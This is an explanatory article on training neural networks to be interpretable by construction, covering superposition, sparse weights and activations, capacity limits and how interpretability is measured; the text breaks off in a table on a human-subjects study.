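# Training neural networks to be interpretable: sparsity, modularity and other constraints imposed during training

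## Explaining a network afterwards or building it to be read

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of this research is post-hoc, meaning that engineers first train a model to perform well, and researchers then study the finished network with tools that played no part in the training. A smaller group of researchers works on built-in interpretability, which some authors call "intrinsic". They restrict the network's architecture or training so that the parts people want to read are the same parts that compute the output.

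Both approaches exist because engineers don't specify how a neural network does its task. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result, and training produces a web of connections too dense for a person to decipher.

### Weights, activations and the transformer

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function:

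$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of $\varphi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. A layer is a row of such neurons, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the network's input. This distinction matters because some methods restrict the weights and others restrict the activations.

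Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or a piece of one) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The loss depends only on the outputs, so a network gets no lower loss for computing them in a way that people can follow.

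Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something back to it. Each coordinate of this vector is called a residual channel. The layers contain two kinds of component, attention and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by a transformer's "neurons". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability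 for each possible next token.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

The obvious way to read a neural network is to find out which inputs activate each neuron and label the neuron accordingly. This works if each neuron represents one feature, meaning a property of the input such as "inside a quoted string".

Individual neurons often seemed not to respond to a single feature. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for labelling each neuron with one feature. The InceptionV1 neuron's activation doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and a strong weight from it to a later neuron is just as ambiguous.

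The leading explanation has been superposition. A network may benefit from representing far more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, but this seldom does harm because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom occur together. On this account, the network does represent the true features, but individual neurons don't line up with them.

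Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original evidence, now thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that apparently unrelated meanings are mostly offshoots of a single one. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his view that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour and also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

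How much to trust those percentages depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata himself says they change with the threshold. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network is the same, so the difference comes from the tools and the standard applied. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers that standard too loose. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since a neuron with a harmless label may do something else in combination with other neurons.

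*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support to Cammarata, though it measures something else. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. One of their examples promotes the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote one of the Gospels.

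If Cammarata is broadly right that ordinary networks are more readable than people believed, the case for building readable ones is weaker, but two reasons for it remain. First, labelling the neurons doesn't fully explain the computation. In an ordinary "dense" network, as OpenAI points out, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and someone still has to explain what those connections do. Second, part of Cammarata's own evidence suggests that design choices made before training can determine how readable a network turns out. He reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but that 99–100% of them became so after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. Engineers had devised those improvements to make networks learn better, and interpretability was a side effect.

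### What the two approaches have to offer

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by causal necessity in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A method is built in if its interpretable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them directly changes what the model does. A layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass meets this test, but a second model trained to imitate the first does not, because editing the imitation has no effect on the original's outputs.

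The definition handles two kinds of network poorly. Some designs let extra information bypass the readable part to preserve performance, and the survey counts these as built-in, with some loss of fidelity. The neurons of an ordinary network also lie on the computing path, so the test separates the two approaches only if it also requires that somebody designed or trained those components to be readable. This is evidently what the survey means by "built-in".

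Post-hoc tools differ in how closely they examine a network's internals. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP perturb the input and measure how the output changes, without looking inside the network. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. They can show that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes an internal component and measures the effect on the output. Gao and colleagues grant that causal interventions are more faithful locally, but object that they produce many fine-grained effects that nobody knows how to combine into an account of the whole model.

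The tool that bears most directly on superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector $x$, expands it into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, each entry of $f$ should represent one feature, and the few nonzero entries for a given input should identify the features present in it.

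$\hat{x}$ never quite equals $x$. The remainder contains whatever the SAE missed, and the list of features doesn't show what that was. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a forum comment, Bushnaq (2024) gave a rough estimate of the damage for the best SAEs of the time. Replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with the SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers requires several SAEs at once, which may increase the damage. Bushnaq added that the damage was hard to see in papers because they tended to report loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes far more training. These estimates are extrapolations from scaling curves, now two years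 old, and Nanda replied at the time that such conversions are hard to do well. Whatever the exact figure, someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour can't assume that it falls in the part that the SAE captured.

Avoiding reconstruction error is the main technical motive for building interpretability in. If the readable parts do the computing, nothing has to be reconstructed. People can still mislabel the parts, and according to the survey, sparse features may remain polysemantic and a built-in explanation can look plausible without being faithful.

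At least one large laboratory has made complete understanding a lower priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused primarily on understanding networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had turned towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Its reasons were mostly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone, and real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post written with colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced a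 similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

These decisions are about where effort will produce useful results soonest, and they are only weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible. They aren't a reason to prefer built-in methods either. A team that has to explain what a deployed model did last month needs tools that work on that model, and training a more readable one from scratch would be too late.

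### Rudin's argument, and the price of legibility

The best-known argument for interpretable models predates the current generation of language models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote about systems that inform decisions on parole, bail and medical care, and argued against explaining opaque models afterwards. Her main point is that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the same model, making the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person relying on it doesn't know which.

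Even a stand-in that matches a model's outputs may not show how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't. Rudin doesn't claim to know that COMPAS is fair. She objects that the stand-in couldn't settle the question, whereas anyone could do so by inspecting a transparent model.

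Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must perform worse, which is the usual objection to them, and she has good evidence for the kinds of problems she works on. A three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than 1%.

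Her evidence comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. A language model has to construct its own features from raw tokens, and no one has a model made of a few readable rules that can write Python. For computer vision, Rudin claims only that designers can build in "some forms" of interpretability without losing accuracy. Gao and colleagues say that models transparent by construction historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. They think recent designs have changed this, but they concede in their list of open problems that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. Rudin's argument about faithfulness therefore carries over to language models fairly well, but her claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy has to be shown again for each method.

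### Where a constraint can go

Designers can apply the constraint at several places in a network:

- On the weights: training forces most connections to be exactly zero, so that each neuron depends on few others.
- On the activations: the connections may be dense, but only a few units can be nonzero on any one input.
- On modules: the designer splits the network into parts, or adds a pressure that makes it split during training, so that different parts take on different jobs.
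- On concepts: the units of one layer each stand for a concept that a person has named, and the prediction has to pass through them.
- On layer functions: the designer swaps an ordinary layer for one whose formula a person can inspect, for instance a sum of curves that each depend on a single input.

The survey divides the field a little differently. Its "functional transparency", "concept alignment" and "explicit modularization" families correspond roughly to layer functions, concepts and modules. It groups sparse weights and sparse activations under "latent sparsity induction", and adds another family, "representational decomposability", for models that keep different factors of meaning in separate vectors or subspaces. Gao and colleagues say that the families overlap. Their sparsity family is broad enough to include the gated MLP layers found in many ordinary language models, which encourage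 selective activation but don't enforce it.

Sparse weights and sparse activations simplify different things. A zero weight removes a connection for every input, so there are permanently fewer connections to trace. A zero activation removes a unit on one input only, and the same unit may be active on the next input with all its thousands of connections. Sparse weights also show most clearly why constraints can be expected to reduce performance. Every sparse network is a dense network with some weights set to zero, so the best sparse network cannot have a lower training loss than the best dense network of the same size.

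## Why readable networks need more capacity

The performance gap between a sparse network and a dense one of the same size depends on how the dense network uses its extra connections. One likely use is superposition, in which features overlap so that the network can represent more of them than it has neurons. If features are not allowed to overlap, the network must either represent fewer of them or have more neurons.

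### A network with too few dimensions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to see there what overlap achieves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ with $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover the original:

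$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. The product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is the amount by which feature $j$, when present, disturbs the reading of feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles to one another and ignores the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, it keeps more features as they become rarer. Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.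 At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Two terms explain this. For the version without a ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the second term always cancels the gain from an extra feature. A ReLU reduces the error from overlap. If only one feature is present and it pushes the reading of another below zero, the ReLU resets that reading to zero, which removes the error. A negative bias $b$ lets the ReLU remove small positive disturbances too. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs that contain several overlapping features. If each feature is present with probability $p$, a given pair occurs together with probability $p^2$, so these inputs quickly become uncommon as features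 get rarer.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows how much a ReLU helps in the smallest case, where two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that ends in a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Feature capacity and the pentagon

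Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define its capacity as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Because the sum in the denominator includes feature $i$ itself, a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Overlap with other features lowers its capacity, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all the features sum to at most the number of dimensions.

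Take the pentagon, five vectors of length 1 in a plane, 72° apart. Each vector has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant vectors at 144°. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are about 0.095 and 0.655. Each feature's capacity is therefore

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4$$

Five features at 0.4 add up to 2, which is all the capacity that two dimensions have.

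Suppose one feature is present with a value of 1 and the bias is zero. The network outputs 1 for that feature, 0.309 for each neighbour and zero for the two distant features. A negative bias can remove the 0.309, but it also makes the outputs for weak features too low. The arrangement fails when two non-neighbouring features occur together, because the network outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them.

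A rule of one feature per dimension would prevent that error, but it would discard three of the five features. The total capacity would still be 2, with 1 for each remaining feature and 0 for each discarded one. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with equally important features that were each present on 5% of inputs. At that rate, about 2% of inputs contain two or more of the five features, while about 14% contain at least one of the three that the rule would discard, so overlap is better here. If each feature were present half the time, about 81% of inputs would contain two or more, so the readings would interfere on most inputs.

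Keeping all five features without overlap takes five dimensions, or 2.5 times the width. In an ordinary network, the number of weights grows faster than the width, because each weight matrix gains both rows and columns. Making every layer 2.5 times as wide multiplies the number of weights by 6.25.

### How training divides the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat the total capacity as a budget. Training lowers the loss most by giving capacity to the features for which a little more of it helps most. At the optimum, every feature with a share between 0 and 1 satisfies

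$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ acts as a common price. A feature that isn't worth this price even at the start gets nothing, and a feature that is still worth more than the price when it has a whole dimension keeps that dimension to itself. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns, so that the first tenth of a dimension helps a feature more than the last tenth. With increasing returns, every feature gets all or nothing.

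Rarity decides which case applies. Scherlis and colleagues solve one example exactly, a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. Feature $i$ gets a partial share when

$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v_i < \lambda$$

Here $k$ is the feature's kurtosis, which is large when a variable is usually zero but occasionally far from it. In their setting, kurtosis is $1.8/p$ for a feature that is present with probability $p$ and, when present, takes a random value between two opposite limits. If the feature is always present, $k$ is 1.8 and no value of $v_i$ satisfies the condition, so it never shares. At $p = 0.1$, it shares if its importance is between 12% and 100% of the condition's upper limit. At $p = 0.01$, the lower end of that range drops to about 1%. How features share depends on the architecture. In the network of Elhage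 and colleagues, they tend to form small separate groups such as pairs and pentagons, whereas in this one all the sharing features overlap in a single large group, which spreads each feature over many neurons.

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising large activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models because so many of the relevant features are rare. As an example, they noted that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the researchers themselves, who presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. Preventing superposition would remove this kind of information first, unless the network were much wider.

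### Computing with overlapping features

The pentagon example covers only how a network stores features, but a network also has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it can do so when features share neurons by training a layer of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each absolute value takes two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each neuron in the trained network handled a single feature when features were common but many when they were very rare, and even then the network computed useful approximations. This result led them to suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

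Anyone who wants to build the large sparse network directly needs to know how much larger it must be. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in an $n$-dimensional space grows exponentially with $n$. If networks could also compute that many features, no readable version could be wide enough.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that the number of neurons in a layer limits how many features it can compute, at least for certain families of logical tasks. Their proof uses a counting argument. Suppose a layer has to rearrange $m$ yes-or-no features into whatever order its weights specify. Each of the $m!$ possible orders requires different weights, so the weights have to hold at least $\log_2 m!$ bits. For 1,000 features that is about 8,530 bits, and representing the features as overlapping directions doesn't reduce it. A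 layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Adler and Shavit prove the same limit for a layer that computes an arbitrary list of ANDs, each of which checks whether two particular features are both present. The limit holds even if the layer makes some errors.

Explicit constructions come fairly close to this limit. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show how a network of width $d$ can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, using extra layers to reduce the accumulated interference. Adler and Shavit's own construction gets close to $d^2$, which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes to applying a threshold after every stage. All of these results assume that few features are active at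 a time, and ANDs of yes-or-no features may be a poor model of what a language model computes. Still, Adler and others later found that small networks trained in the usual way develop one of the mechanisms in the construction.

The limit caps the extra capacity that built-in interpretability requires. Ignoring constant factors, a layer of 1,000 neurons can compute at most about 100,000 features of this kind, so a version with one neuron per feature would be at most about 100 times as wide. A layer that wide is demanding but possible. The problem is that a dense matrix between two such layers has 10 billion weights, compared with a million in the original.

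### Why zeros make width affordable

Most of those 10 billion weights would be unnecessary. An AND needs only two incoming connections, so 100,000 ANDs need 200,000 nonzero weights. For the rearrangement task, a layer with one neuron per feature can rearrange 1,000 features using 1,000 nonzero weights, each equal to 1, out of a million possible positions. The positions of these weights encode all 8,530 bits. A narrow dense layer has to encode the same information in the values of its weights, which is much harder for a person to read.

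*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of language models whose weights are mostly zero, uses this reasoning to explain why enlarging a sparse model helps. Let $N$ be the total number of weights and $L_0$ the number that are nonzero. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of $L_0 \log N$ bits. If $N$ grows while $L_0$ stays fixed, the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways during training.

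The exact count is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $L_0$ positions out of $N$. Suppose that a network has one million nonzero weights:

| Total weights | Share that are nonzero | Bits needed to specify their positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | all | 0 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 4.7 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 million |

The larger network can also do anything the smaller one can, because it can leave its extra neurons disconnected. When the same number of connections is spread over more neurons, each neuron has fewer connections to trace. Capability and readability can therefore improve together, as they did in the OpenAI models. Making a model sparser without changing its size improved readability but reduced capability.

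The benefit grows slowly, however. Once most weights are zero, each tenfold increase in $N$ adds only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. The compute and memory needed for training can grow much faster, since OpenAI's method computes gradients and keeps optimiser statistics for all $N$ weights, including those currently at zero. Training may also fail to find a good network among the larger number available.

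### Monosemantic solutions that cost no loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that networks may overlap features even when they have plenty of room, not only when they lack it, as assumed so far. They compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix, then trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover them. Each training input contained 8 features on average. To test the neurons, they fed the network one feature at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed activation.

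Networks trained with different learning rates (the step size of each training update) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and 5 more had two. At low rates, the network had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron silent unless its own feature stands out from the interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases around −1, let them decay slowly towards zero, and switched off the decay for the second half of training. The networks then became mostly monosemantic at every learning rate shown, with a comparable loss. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of input dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons together add a small, nearly linear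 correction to all the outputs.

This is good evidence that polysemantic neurons can be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe another case in which polysemantic neurons don't indicate a lack of capacity. Features can be at right angles to one another but rotated relative to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to several of them. A rotation can separate these features without adding width.

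In Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, a network needed more neurons than features to give each feature its own neuron without increasing the loss. When they varied the width, the monosemantic networks did slightly better than the others above 512 neurons, and slightly worse at 256, 384 and 512. They tentatively concluded that networks use polysemantic neurons to compensate for having too few neurons. Monosemantic neurons also depended on features being rare. Almost none remained when about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, were present at once.

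Jermyn and colleagues also tried to use sparse weights to reduce the computation that the extra width required, but failed. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. However, they had fixed the connections at random before training. Training could adjust the values of the nonzero weights but not their positions, so the network couldn't use any of the $L_0 \log N$ bits. This probably contributed to the failure, and OpenAI's method avoids the problem by choosing during training which weights to keep.

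### Does this hold for language models?

Whether language models can be monosemantic without a higher loss depends first on how many features they use. Adler and Shavit cite earlier work that identified about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The researchers who did that work thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. If so, the model likely has far more features than neurons, and Jermyn and colleagues' own results suggest that separating them would raise the loss. The count is uncertain because it comes from sparse autoencoders, which Shi and colleagues warn can split one feature into several.

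Some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves room for improvement. The closest parallel in a full-size network is Cammarata's report that ordinary design improvements made InceptionV1's last layer readable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also cites experiments by Kong and colleagues (2025) in which reducing interference between features improved performance without changing the number of parameters. Neither result shows that a language model could eliminate overlap between features without getting worse.

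Monosemantic solutions may also become harder to find as tasks get more complicated. When Jermyn and colleagues moved from recovering features to computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but starting with negative biases was no longer enough to find them reliably. The method also needed a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases, and very slow decay required very long training runs. It worked with GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, but they gave up on SoLU, an activation function meant to encourage monosemantic neurons, because the networks behaved too differently.

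## How interpretability and its cost are measured

Jermyn and colleagues could count monosemantic neurons because they had created the features themselves. For language models and image classifiers, researchers have to estimate readability indirectly. Some scores measure how small a computation is, and others measure how well someone can describe or predict what a unit does. A model can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

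### Circuit size

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use circuit size as their main score. They take a trained model and 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removes as many nodes as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or roughly 86% probability on the right token. It removes a node by mean ablation, which fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data. The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge.

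The score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in each task's circuit, so one huge circuit doesn't dominate the score. Circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, while their ordinary average is 505. On this measure, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss.

Part of any such difference comes simply from having fewer nonzero weights. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense layer has 400 edges between them. A layer with one nonzero weight in 100 would have about 4 if those weights were spread evenly, whatever the nodes represent. A low count means there is less to trace, but people may still not understand the nodes, and a small circuit may misrepresent what the full model does. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day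 per circuit.

### Descriptions tested on new text

Automated explanation scores assess one unit at a time. A language model is given passages on which the unit is active and writes a description. Using only this description, a model then predicts the unit's activity on other text. In the original version, which Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the model predicts an activation for each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions that need less computation. In "detection", the model predicts which passages contain an activating token. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the unit.

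In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a test of this kind on a small language model that allows only eight neurons per MLP layer to be active at a time. They sampled 100 neurons. For each one, GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The neurons averaged 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model's margin over guessing is about three and a half times the dense model's. Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% improvement, which compares the raw scores.

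The choice of examples makes this test easier than it sounds. The active examples are more likely to include strong activations than weak ones, so a description can ignore weak activations with little effect on its score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random text alone than on a mixture of random and top-activating text, although SAE features still score higher than the alternatives.

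The test also uses equal numbers of active and silent examples, whereas the average neuron in the sparse model is active on only about one token in a thousand, since 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at once. A description that fits every active example and wrongly fits 10% of the silent ones would score 0.95 in the test, but in running text only about 1 in 100 of its matches would be correct. A high score therefore shows that the description separates strong activity from silence, but it may still predict poorly when the neuron will be active.

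### Scores for vision units

Image classifiers allow a more direct comparison, because people can mark where in a picture a concept appears. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with a collection of images in which people had labelled the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit $k$, they marked the locations where its activation was in the top 0.5%, which gives a mask $M_k$. If $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the images:

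$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this "intersection over union" exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

The threshold is low: two regions of equal size with a score of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the low threshold and adds that even a good match wouldn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. The low threshold is partly excusable because each unit marks so few locations. A unit that responded only inside a concept covering 5% of the image area would score no more than 0.1. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The count is therefore better suited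 to comparing networks than to establishing what a particular unit means.

Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether performance depends on readable units. They randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, even though reversing it before the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore have to measure readability separately from performance.

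Vision units can also be tested without a list of concepts. A person sees some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) presents more than 130,000 responses from this task. The responses show no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how easily people understand it, which is a reason not to treat sparsity as a measure of interpretability.

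Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that compares images. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

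Here $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), also called the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices, and guessing gives a score of 0.5.

The MIS predicts human performance well. Its correlation with people's scores on individual units is 0.80, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human answers limits the correlation to 0.82. When they tested 236 new participants, the units with the lowest MIS were the hardest for people. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the standard MIS uses only the images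 with the most extreme activations, so a unit can score well even if nobody can explain its weaker responses.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes tests in which people do more than choose between two images. Participants click where they think a feature is active in an image and describe the feature in words. The researchers then measure how well the descriptions fit the images and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

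### Whether people can predict the model

People who can read a model's individual units can't necessarily predict the behaviour of the whole model. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), human studies most often measure "simulability", whether people can predict a model's behaviour in new circumstances. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both simulability and its usefulness in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people.

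Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others used one with eight. In each group, some could see the formula ("clear") and others couldn't ("black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that the two models gave identical rounded predictions. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

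In the first two experiments, participants practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The clear two-input model was the easiest to simulate, as expected. But participants followed its predictions no more closely than those of the eight-input black box, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but worse than the model alone.

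The last apartments tested whether people could catch a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did seeing the formula make the error harder to correct? |
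|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
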